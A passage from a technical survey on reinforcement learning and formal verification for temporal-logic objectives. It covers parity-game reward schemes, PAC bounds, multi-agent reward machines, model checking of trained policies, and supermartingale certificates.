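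Guessing at random does not help either. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) describe a small device for MDPs with parity conditions, under which the highest number, or color, that recurs forever must be odd. After a random delay, the device takes as its guess the pair of colors it has just read, such as 2 and 3. It can later switch to a higher pair but not to a lower one. They prove that this is correct in the limit if only the controller makes choices, but show that an opponent can exploit it. The opponent repeats color 3 until the device guesses 2 and 3, then moves to a state where only color 1 recurs. This satisfies the parity condition because 1 is odd, but the device still requires another 3, which never appears.

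As with hidden labels, deterministic parity and Rabin automata avoid the problem. So do nondeterministic automata that are good for games, meaning that some rule can make the automaton's choices using only the labels read so far and still accept every run that satisfies the objective. Büchi automata with this property can express no more than deterministic Büchi automata, so FG a still needs a richer acceptance condition.

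### Rewards for a parity condition

Bozkurt and colleagues build the product of the game and a deterministic parity automaton. On this product, both sides have optimal policies that are deterministic and memoryless. Let κ be the number of colors, numbered from 0 to κ − 1, and c the color of the current state. With a small parameter ε, the return G depends on the return G′ from the next state as follows:

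G = ε^(κ−c) + (1 − ε^(κ−c)) G′ if c is odd,

G = (1 − ε^(κ−c)) G′ if c is even.

Higher colors thus have larger rewards and stronger discounts. With two colors, this is the earlier two-discount reward with γ_B = 1 − ε and γ = 1 − ε².

Hahn and colleagues instead end the game with probability ε^(κ−c) when it visits color c, as a win if c is odd and a loss if c is even. For any two policies, the probability of a win satisfies the same equations as the expected return in Bozkurt and colleagues' method. The two methods therefore rank policies identically and differ only in how the learner receives the reward.

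Both methods undervalue success that takes longer, as the two-discount reward does in an MDP. A small enough ε always gives an optimal policy, but how small it must be again depends on unknown probabilities.

Both groups learn the values with minimax Q-learning, which Littman introduced in 1994. It differs from ordinary Q-learning only in the value it assigns to the next state, which is the highest Q-value there if the controller chooses the action and the lowest if the opponent does. The learner plays both sides during training because it can only prepare for opponent moves that it has encountered.

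In 2020, Bozkurt and colleagues had first tried deriving rewards from a Rabin automaton. A single Rabin pair amounts to three colors (2 for bad states, 1 for good states and 0 for the rest), so the reward needs three discount factors and leads to an optimal policy. With several pairs, their method no longer guarantees an optimal policy. If the controller has to rely on one pair at a time, the opponent can exploit its choice. The opponent may also need memory that a Rabin automaton does not provide, as in the earlier task of violating FG ¬left ∨ FG ¬right. A tabular learner on the product with that automaton would then train against an opponent that is too weak.

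### Two faster versions and a test

Many colors slow down learning because they bring some discount factors very close to 1. With seven colors and ε = 0.01, the discount factor for color 0 is 1 − 10⁻¹⁴. Bozkurt and colleagues let the learner start as if there were only one color. Each time the run visits a color above those in use, the learner has probability τ of extending the range to include it. Colors that appear only a few times rarely trigger this, so the learner can often keep the stronger discounts that come with fewer colors.

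The shortcut is correct as ε tends to 0 if τ shrinks more slowly than ε. With the settings they used, ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, even a policy that satisfies the formula with certainty has a value of at most about 0.91, because every step before the first extension is discounted by 0.99 and can earn no reward.

Their other shortcut lets the controller choose one odd color to rely on and later switch to a higher color, but not back. The learner then needs only three discount factors, however many colors there are. In the limit, the resulting value is only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, because the opponent can see the choice.

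Bozkurt and colleagues tested all three versions and Hahn and colleagues' sinks on grids where an opponent could make the robot slip sideways with probability 0.2. The robot had to avoid danger cells and either stay at a charger or stay in the workspace and keep returning to both a charger and a second cell. The automaton had four states and five colors. They used the model checker PRISM to compute how well each learned policy did against the worst-case opponent, and the curves are averages over ten training runs.

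| Best way to satisfy the formula | All colors at once | Colors added when needed | One chosen color | Sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at a charger outside the workspace (color 3) | fast | almost as fast | almost as fast | slow |
| Stay at a charger in the workspace (color 1) | not before 10⁸ steps | fast | fastest | not within 10⁹ steps |
| Patrol the workspace (colors 1 and 3) | slow | fastest | failed | failed |

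The guessing problem also occurs in the patrol grid. The opponent could pull the robot into a cell where it needed color 1 when the controller relied on color 3, and pull it out again when the controller relied on color 1.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sink-based method. With ε = 0.01, the probability of a win at color 1 was ε⁴, or 10⁻⁸, per step, and episodes lasted only 1,000 steps. With ε = 0.1, the probability would have been 10⁻⁴. In their own experiments, Hahn and colleagues chose ε separately for each game, between 0.003 and 0.1, and continued every episode until it reached a sink.

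They tested 14 games with up to 99,241 states. After training, they fixed the controller's policy and computed its probability of success against the best reply. In 13 games, this probability was within 0.01 of the game's value. In Penney's game, for example, two players each pick a sequence of three coin flips, and the player whose sequence comes up first wins. The value for the controller is 1/3, and the learned policy reached 0.33. The exception was a 45,784-state game between two robots, where the policy reached 0.94 instead of 1 after 17 minutes of training. But 12 of the 14 games had only two colors, so the experiments barely test the case in which powers of ε become a problem.

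Bozkurt and colleagues also trained a neural network to control a simulated robot arm, which had to repeatedly touch two balls, eventually stay within a boundary around them and never touch a third ball. The opponent chose the third ball's position from five random options at the start of each episode. The policy was nearly optimal by their measure after about 1.4 million steps. The measure counted an episode as a success if the arm touched both balls at least five times in the last 100 steps and avoided the third, but it ignored the boundary. The opponent also moved only once per episode, so this experiment tests the method less severely than the grids do.

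### An explicit value for the parameter

In *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, Berthon, Katoen and Zhou (2025) calculate sink probabilities that are small enough for every game of a given size. Hahn and colleagues had proved their own reduction correct in the limit. They had also proved that optimal policies carry over for every sufficiently small ε, but they did not say how small ε has to be. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou overlook this second result when they write that Hahn and colleagues proved correctness only in the limit.

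Let n be the number of states, M the largest denominator of any transition probability and p_min the smallest nonzero one. Two pairs of policies whose success probabilities differ must differ by more than

1 / ((n!)² M^(2n²)),

because each probability solves a system of linear equations with bounded fractions. Berthon and colleagues choose the sink probabilities so that the total distortion is too small to close this gap. For the most important color, the sink probability may be at most

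p_minⁿ / (8 (n!)² M^(2n²)),

and each less important color needs a further reduction of similar size. With three states and probabilities in tenths, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ for the most important color and 10⁻⁴⁷ for the next. A learner would practically never see a sink.

The result is useful for programs that are given a full model of the game. Even numbers this small take only polynomially many digits to write down, so any solver for games about reaching a target can also solve parity games. Berthon and colleagues think this approach is unlikely to be efficient in practice.

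### Guarantees from finitely many samples

*Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Stochastic Games with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wen and Topcu, 2016) gives a PAC algorithm for games in which the controller must satisfy a formula with probability 1 and also maximize discounted reward. Wen and Topcu assume that the controller can satisfy the formula against every opponent and that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express the formula, which excludes FG home. Under these assumptions, they prove that for any chosen tolerance, some memoryless policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and comes within that tolerance of the best reward.

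In the earlier example, an agent received a reward of 1 each time it chose a but had to choose b infinitely often. If it chooses b with probability 0.001 at every step, it satisfies the condition with probability 1, and its expected discounted return is 99.9 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues if the learner knows which transitions are possible. Bozkurt and colleagues report that a later version of the method makes this assumption. Whether the controller can win with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities, so the learner can work out the safe choices in advance and use its samples only for the discounted reward, which is PAC-learnable.

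*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* shows that no guarantee is possible if the opponent tries to prevent learning. Suppose the opponent moves first and has an action that leads straight to the controller's target. A sensible opponent would never take this action in a real game, but could take it in every training episode. The controller would then win every episode and learn nothing about the rest of the game.

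Both sides therefore have to cooperate during training. In earlier work, they shared their data and used a common algorithm. The 2026 method lets each side learn separately. Each side sees the state only on its own turn and never sees the other's actions. The number of samples is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the inverses of the tolerance and failure probability, and a version of the expected conditional distance for games.

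That distance is harder to define in a game, because an opponent can gain from delay. In one example, the controller can take a gamble that reaches the target with probability 0.9, or hand the move to the opponent. The opponent can then take an action that gives the controller a 0.8 chance, or stall, which gives the controller a 0.001 chance per step. Over a horizon of 100 steps, stalling is better for the opponent, since the controller reaches the target less than 10% of the time. In the unlimited game, stalling lets the controller eventually reach the target with probability 1. Stalling becomes the worse choice only when more than about 1,600 steps remain, so a learner that uses a shorter horizon trains the opponent to stall, which is a mistake in the unlimited game.

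This guarantee covers only reachability. The sinks turn a parity game into a reachability game. But with five colors and ε = 0.01, the chance of reaching a sink can be as low as 10⁻¹⁰ per step, and the number of samples grows with the time it takes to reach one.

### Splitting a reward machine among teammates

If several agents share one formula and a central program observes everything and controls them all, the team is a single agent in an MDP, and all the earlier results apply. The difficulty is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so four robots with five actions each have 625 joint actions. In 2021, Neary, Xu and others proposed instead splitting the team's reward machine into a smaller machine for each agent.

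Suppose robot 1 must press a button that opens a door, and robot 2 must then reach a goal behind it. The team's machine has three states: "closed", "open" and "done". To split the machine between the robots, the designer lists the events each robot can observe and, for each robot, merges the states that differ only by events that robot cannot observe.

1. Robot 1 observes only the button. For this robot, "open" and "done" become one state, so its task is just to press the button.
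2. Robot 2 observes both the button and the goal, so it keeps all three states.
3. The designer runs the two small machines together, with the button as a shared event, and checks that they behave exactly like the team's machine.

The check would fail if robot 2 could observe only the goal. Its machine would then accept a visit to the goal before the door opened, so both robots could finish their own tasks without completing the team's. Neary and colleagues set out this check in *Reward machines for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning*. *SpecMAGIC* (2026), which concerns teams that must generalize across specifications, cites later work on finding such task splits automatically.

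When the check succeeds, the team completes its task exactly when every robot completes its own. Let V₁, …, V_N be the robots' success probabilities when they act together. The team's probability V then satisfies

V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1) ≤ V ≤ the smallest Vᵢ.

The lower bound holds because the probability that at least one robot fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. Two robots that each succeed with probability 0.9 complete the team's task with probability between 0.8 and 0.9. For ten such robots, the lower bound is 0. To guarantee that the team succeeds with probability at least 0.9, each of the ten would need to succeed with probability 0.99.

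Each robot can train alone if a program simulates its teammates' signals, but the best policies for the separate tasks may not form the best team policy. Suppose robot 1 can reach a nearby button with probability 0.95 or a distant one with probability 0.9, and each button opens a different door for robot 2. Robot 2 reaches the goal half the time through the door opened by the nearby button, and always through the other. Robot 1 learns to choose the nearby button because that maximizes its own reward, so the team succeeds with probability 0.475 instead of 0.9. Training the robots separately is safe only if they affect each other solely through the events in their machines, and here robot 2's chance of success also depends on which door robot 1 opens.

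### When each agent has its own formula

When each agent has its own formula, "optimal" can mean several things. An agent can treat all the others as opponents and maximize the probability of satisfying its formula that it can guarantee whatever they do. This is often too pessimistic. For example, if two robots must each cross a narrow bridge again and again, either can block it forever, so each can guarantee only a probability of 0, although both succeed with probability 1 if they take turns.

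A designer who controls all the agents can maximize either the probability that all formulas hold or the sum of their separate probabilities. These goals can conflict. Suppose that under one joint policy, robot 1 always succeeds and robot 2 succeeds half the time, while under another, both succeed with probability 0.7 and otherwise both fail. The first policy has the higher sum, 1.5 versus 1.4, but it satisfies both formulas with probability only 0.5.

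Agents that choose independently may instead reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its own satisfaction probability by changing its policy alone. If one agent's formula is the negation of the other's, every equilibrium gives the value of the game. Otherwise, some equilibria can be worse than others, even if the agents have the same formula. Suppose two robots carrying a table must choose the same door to get through. They succeed with probability 0.9 at the left door and with probability 1 at the right. If both choose left, neither gains by switching alone, so their success probability can stay at 0.9.

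*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first learning method for groups of agents with several LTL formulas. The algorithm, Almanac, is an actor-critic method, which learns policies together with estimates of their value and uses the estimates to gradually improve the policies. Hammond and colleagues prove that Almanac is correct and converges, even with function approximation, which most proofs for single agents do not cover.

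Policies that improve in small steps can converge to a joint policy that is not the best one. In the table example, if both robots choose the right-hand door with the same probability, and that probability is below about 0.47, either robot improves the team's chances by choosing left more often, so step-by-step improvement leads both to the worse door. A proof of convergence also doesn't establish how many samples are enough to learn good policies. The two-button environments rule out such a number for teams too, since a single agent is a team of one.

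## Checking the probability a trained policy achieves

Convergence proofs describe what happens if training never ends, but a user needs to know the satisfaction probability of the policy they have when training stops. Researchers often report the learner's value estimate for the start state or the share of successful test episodes instead. Either number can be far from the satisfaction probability.

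Suppose a robot charges at every step, but each step has a 0.0001 chance of breaking it permanently, and the formula is GF charging. The robot is certain to break down eventually, so the satisfaction probability is 0. Yet it survives about 90% of 1,000-step tests (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Under the sink reward with ζ = 0.99, even a learner with exactly correct values would estimate the satisfaction probability at 0.99. Longer tests help, since only 37% of runs last 10,000 steps, but for any test length, a robot with a low enough breakdown rate would still survive most tests.

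Tests of limited length can also underestimate the satisfaction probability. A robot that finds its goal with probability 0.001 per step satisfies F goal with probability 1, but it reaches the goal within 1,000 steps only 63% of the time. Guo and colleagues define the satisfaction probability over infinite runs, but their benchmark scores, like those for DeepLTL, come from episodes of limited length.

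### Exact probabilities from a known model

Given a model of the environment, a model checker can compute a policy's satisfaction probability exactly, much as it computes the best possible one. The policy fixes every choice, so its product with the environment and a deterministic automaton is a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices. Instead of end components, the model checker looks for closed sets of states, which a run cannot leave and within which every state can reach every other. It assigns the value 1 to states in accepting closed sets and 0 to states in the other closed sets. It then finds the values of the remaining states by solving x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) x(s′), summing over the possible next states s′.

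For the charging robot, the only closed set is the broken state, so the program returns 0.

Shao and Kwiatkowska built this check into their experiments. They criticize earlier work for judging policies by their values or rewards, although *Mungojerrie* already had its own model checker. Every 10,000 training steps, their program writes the environment and current policy as a Markov chain in PRISM's input language, and PRISM computes the probability of satisfying the objective. On the frozen lake, this gives 120 exact measurements per training run.

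The chain includes the automaton's jumps as extra steps, but PRISM checks the formula on the environment's labels. A policy that satisfies the formula after a badly timed jump therefore counts as satisfying it, though it would not in the product. The extra steps repeat a label, which can change the result only for formulas with the operator X.

One grid was designed to mislead the learner. The task is FG a ∧ G ¬c. Going up from the start leads through a row of cells labeled a to an unlabeled dead end, so this route always fails. Going down leads to a gate, which lets the robot into a corridor with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends it to c. The corridor ends in a cell labeled a, where the robot can stay forever, so the best satisfaction probability is 0.8. If each accepting visit gave a reward of 0.5, with an ordinary discount factor of 0.99, the upper route would have a value of about 0.98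 and the lower one about 0.72. The learner would then assign its highest value to a policy that never succeeds.

Shao and Kwiatkowska's learner reached the optimum when its growing rewards were capped at U = 0.1 and γ was 0.99, but not when U was raised to 0.5 or γ was lowered to 0.9. Stricter settings than necessary, such as U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995, did not worsen the result. Hasanbeig and colleagues' method did not converge to the optimum on the same grid. Reward curves would have shown these results less clearly, because each method assigns different rewards to the same behavior.

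### Building only the states that a neural policy reaches

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool that queries a neural network policy one state at a time. Starting from the initial state, the tool gets the network's action, adds the states that this action can lead to, and repeats the process for each new state. It then passes the finished chain to the model checker Storm. The network's size and structure do not matter, since the tool only needs the actions the network chooses.

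The 2022 experiments ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| Task | States in the full model | States under the policy | Time to build the chain | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 5 s | under 1 s |
| Crazy Climber (Atari game) | 57,344 | 8,193 | 175 s | under 1 s |
| James Bond (Atari game) | 172,032 | 159,744 | 1,997 s | under 1 s |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 s | 314 s |
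| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 s | failed |

The taxi policy visits only 3% of the states. The collision policies visit almost all of them, but fixing the policy still removes about three quarters of the transitions. On a 10 × 10 grid, Storm ran out of memory on the full model with 119 million transitions, but it could check the chain induced by the policy, which had 29 million. Querying the network takes most of the time.

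On the small frozen lake, the tool computed a probability of 0.18 that an agent controlled by a trained network falls into the water. This is close to the best possible, since Hahn and colleagues' learner reached the goal on such a lake with probability 0.823.

In *COOL-MC*, a later paper on bridge maintenance, Gross (2026) checked a network that plans repairs for three bridges over 20 years. The policy reaches 27,856 of the model's 156,579 states, and the check took 51.1 seconds. A bridge fails with probability 0.0355 under this policy, while the best policy avoids failure entirely. Gross concludes that the policy is suboptimal, but the reward also penalizes repair costs. The check alone does not show whether the gap comes from incomplete training or from a reward that accepts some risk of failure to save money.

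The tool requires discrete states and actions and a memoryless policy. A policy that depends on the automaton's state counts as memoryless if the user adds the automaton to the model. The published checks concern reaching or avoiding certain states. Checking a recurrence formula would also require adding the automaton.

### Estimates from a simulator

Without a model, one can run the fixed policy many times in a simulator and count successes. Suppose each run ends with a clear verdict, as it does for a formula about the first 100 steps. Let p be the true probability and p̂ the share of successes in N independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality gives

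P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, N must be at least ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. N does not depend on the number of states, so this works for environments far too large for a model checker. An error of 0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs. If the policy never fails in 18,445 runs, a sharper bound puts its failure probability below about 0.00016 with 95% confidence.

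The bound assumes that the user chose the policy before the tests. If someone tests 100 policies and keeps the one with the best score, that score is probably too high, partly through luck. For the bound to hold for all 100 policies at once, each needs 41,471 runs.

A finite simulated run cannot by itself show whether GF charging holds. We also have to detect that the run has settled in a closed set, which requires a lower bound on p_min. In 2016, Daca, Henzinger and others published a method that does this for a fixed policy if the simulator shows the current state.

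1. During the run, keep track of the set of states that it currently keeps revisiting.
2. Once the run has visited every state in this set k times without leaving, treat the set as closed. If the set has an exit, the chance of missing it is at most (1 − p_min)ᵏ.
3. Count the run as a success if the set is accepting.
4. Start a new run, and estimate the probability from the share of successes.

A run may appear to settle several times before it does. The method therefore requires more visits for each new set, to keep the total chance of a mistake small.

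For the charging robot, p_min is 0.0001, and reducing the error to 1% takes about 46,000 visits to the charging state. The robot has a 99% chance of breaking down before then, so the method almost always detects the failure. If the user assumes too high a p_min, the method can count most runs as successes, as in the earlier leaking-room example.

The 2019 algorithm of Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger pools the visits from all runs, so fifty runs of 1,000 steps provide enough visits for the charging robot, although no single run does.

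### Certificates for continuous systems

Counting visits to single states is useless when the robot's position is continuous. Hasanbeig and colleagues compute their probability estimates only for finite state spaces and rely on experiments for continuous ones. A supermartingale certificate can provide a proof instead. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.

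A certificate for GF charger is a function W that assigns every state a nonnegative number. In states without a charger, W must fall by at least ε on average in the next step. In states with a charger, it may rise by at most a fixed M on average. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) presents this as a special case of a more general certificate.

If such a function exists, the policy satisfies GF charger with probability 1. Suppose W is 5 in the current state and ε is 0.5. The robot must then reach a charger within 10 steps on average, since otherwise the expected value of W would fall below 0. W is still finite after the visit, so the robot must reach a charger again, and so on forever.

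*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) introduced the first certificate of this kind for every omega-regular objective. It uses a deterministic automaton with a Streett condition, which consists of pairs (A, B). A run satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. Each pair needs its own function W on the product:

- in A but outside B, W falls by at least ε on average;
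- outside both A and B, W does not rise on average;
- in B, W may rise by a bounded amount.

For FG home, A contains all states away from home and B is empty. W falls by at least ε on average at each step the robot is away, and it never rises on average, so the expected number of steps away from home over the whole run is at most the initial value of W divided by ε. The number of steps away is therefore finite with probability 1, so FG home holds with probability 1.

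### Certifying a probability below 1

These certificates prove only that an objective holds with probability 1. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, extended them to lower probabilities by adding a second function. This safety function is at most η < 0 at the start and at least 0 wherever the automaton can no longer accept. While it is at or below 0, it must fall by at least ε on average, and its possible changes in one step must lie in a range of width M. It then stays negative forever with probability at least

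1 − exp(8ηε/M²).

W has to meet its conditions only where the safety function is at or below 0. Together, the two functions prove that the policy satisfies the objective with at least this probability.

The main example is a point that starts between 2 and 3 on a line and moves by a random amount between −2 and 1 at each step. It should be at or below 0 infinitely often, but it freezes if it ever passes 100. One possible choice of W is W(x) = x + 2 to the right of −2 and W(x) = 0 elsewhere. The point moves left by 0.5 per step on average, so ε is 0.5. With x − 100 as the safety function, η is −97 and M is 3, and the formula gives a probability of at least 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

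The bound can be quite loose. If the point froze beyond 10 instead, η would be −7 and the formula would guarantee only 0.955, but the true probability would be above 0.9999. This is because e^(1.5x) also never rises on average while the point moves. For the point to get from 3 to 10, e^(1.5x) would have to grow by a factor of e^10.5, or about 36,000, and the probability of that is at most 1/36,000.

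*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) uses Streett automata to give both upper and lower bounds on the probability that a policy satisfies its objective. An upper bound can show that a policy is bad, whereas a low lower bound may only mean that nobody has found a good certificate.

If polynomials describe the system, a program can search for the certificate. Henzinger and colleagues write both functions as polynomials with unknown coefficients, turn the conditions into polynomial inequalities, and use a solver to find the coefficients. The same search can find a controller along with its certificate. They tested a prototype on several random walks.

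### Learning a certificate and then checking it

A neural network can represent more complicated functions than a polynomial can, but training it on sampled states proves nothing about the states in between. A common way to verify the trained network is as follows.

1. Cover the state space with a grid, so that every state lies within a distance d of a grid point.
2. Compute a number K that limits how fast the average change in W can vary from one state to another.
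3. At each grid point, bound the average next value of W from above and require W to fall by at least ε + Kd. It then falls by at least ε everywhere.
4. If a grid point fails, refine the grid or add the point to the training data and train again.

With K = 10 and d = 0.005, the extra margin is 0.05. The number of points to check grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A spacing of 0.01 takes about 10,000 points on a unit square and about 10¹² on a unit cube in six dimensions. The check also requires the system's equations and the noise distribution, so a simulator alone is not enough.

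In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) list neural methods of this kind for stability, reaching a target, and reaching a target safely. They know of none that handles omega-regular objectives in general, and propose getting the certificate from reinforcement learning itself.

For GF charger, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step at a charger. Let V be the policy's discounted return from each state, and let W = 1/(1 − γ) − V. In a state without a charger, V equals γ times its expected value at the next step, so V rises on average and W falls.

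Suppose a robot passes a charger once every ten steps and γ is 0.99. V is about 10.46 at the charger and 9.55 one step later, so W rises from 89.54 to 90.45. W then falls by about 0.1 per step until the next visit. For the charging robot that can break down, the check fails in the broken state, where V is 0 and W stays at 100.

This plain reward can mislead a learner, but it is harmless here because the certificate only has to establish that a given policy succeeds. If the learner has chosen a policy that risks failure, the conditions fail in at least one state the policy can reach.

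The theorem requires the expected wait for the next charger to be at most some H in every state. W then falls by at least (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ per step on average. With γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, this guaranteed decrease is only 4 × 10⁻⁷, while W can be as large as 100. A neural network would have to be extremely accurate to preserve such a small decrease. With K = 10, a grid check would need every state to lie within about 4 × 10⁻⁸ of a grid point.

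For general Streett pairs, this reward function must also give a positive reward in regions where the policy will never visit A or B again, so the user has to know these regions. Abate and colleagues give a second reward function that avoids this requirement. It gives a reward of r_B in B and a penalty of r_A in the rest of A, and discounts only in states that are in A or B. H is now an upper bound on the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B, and the ratio r_B/r_A must be at least (γ^(−H−1) − 1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a ratio of 10 is enough for H = 7, but H = 1,000 requires a ratio of about 2.3 million.

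Abate and colleagues tested both rewards on a slippery maze with 400 cells and eight formulas. For each formula, they took one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not. They computed the exact values from the known model and checked the conditions in every reachable product state. The certificates were valid for all eight good policies and invalid for the other eight. PRISM computed probabilities of 1 for the good policies and between 0.02 and 0.83 for the others. The experiment confirms the theorems, but PRISM already provides the answer in finite mazes, and more precisely, since the certificate is invalid whether the probability is 0.02 or 0.83. They leave continuous systems, where a certificate would be most useful, to future work.

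Some policies succeed with probability 1 but have no certificate of this kind. For example, a point that moves left or right on the integers with equal probability returns to 0 infinitely often with probability 1, but its average return time is infinite, so no W can fall by a fixed ε at every step. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) gives certificates that also exist for such policies when the system has countably many states. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) checks certificates while the system runs. This avoids a grid over the whole state space, but it can find violations only in states the system visits.

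### Wrong labels, models and formulas

Each of these checks can be done correctly and still give a misleading result. Suppose a robot must repeatedly visit a charger and then a printer, but its camera misidentifies a cupboard as the charger. The robot's copy of the automaton advances when the robot reaches the cupboard, so the robot never charges. A model checker that updates the automaton with the correct labels would still report a probability of 1.

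A small error in the model can greatly change the probability computed for an infinite run. If the model of the charging robot omits the 0.0001 chance of a breakdown, the exact result for GF charging is 1 instead of 0. In the bridge study, Gross made up many of the probabilities for how fast the bridges decay and advises caution with the absolute numbers.

The same problem can arise in a model built from real data. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used a model based on about 17,000 patient records and trained a policy that achieved the highest survival probability possible in that model. Further analysis showed that the policy relied mostly on earlier doses rather than the patient's changing condition. Gross suggests that such a rule may not work for patients outside the data, a risk that could not be seen from the survival probability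 alone.

The formula can also fail to express what the designer wants. A robot that parks at its charger and never works satisfies GF charging with probability 1. In the bridge study, the model ends after 20 years, so later failures do not count, even though the bridges would still be in use. When Gross changed the policy's input to always indicate the last four years, the failure probability rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754. The policy had apparently learned to neglect maintenance as the end approached.
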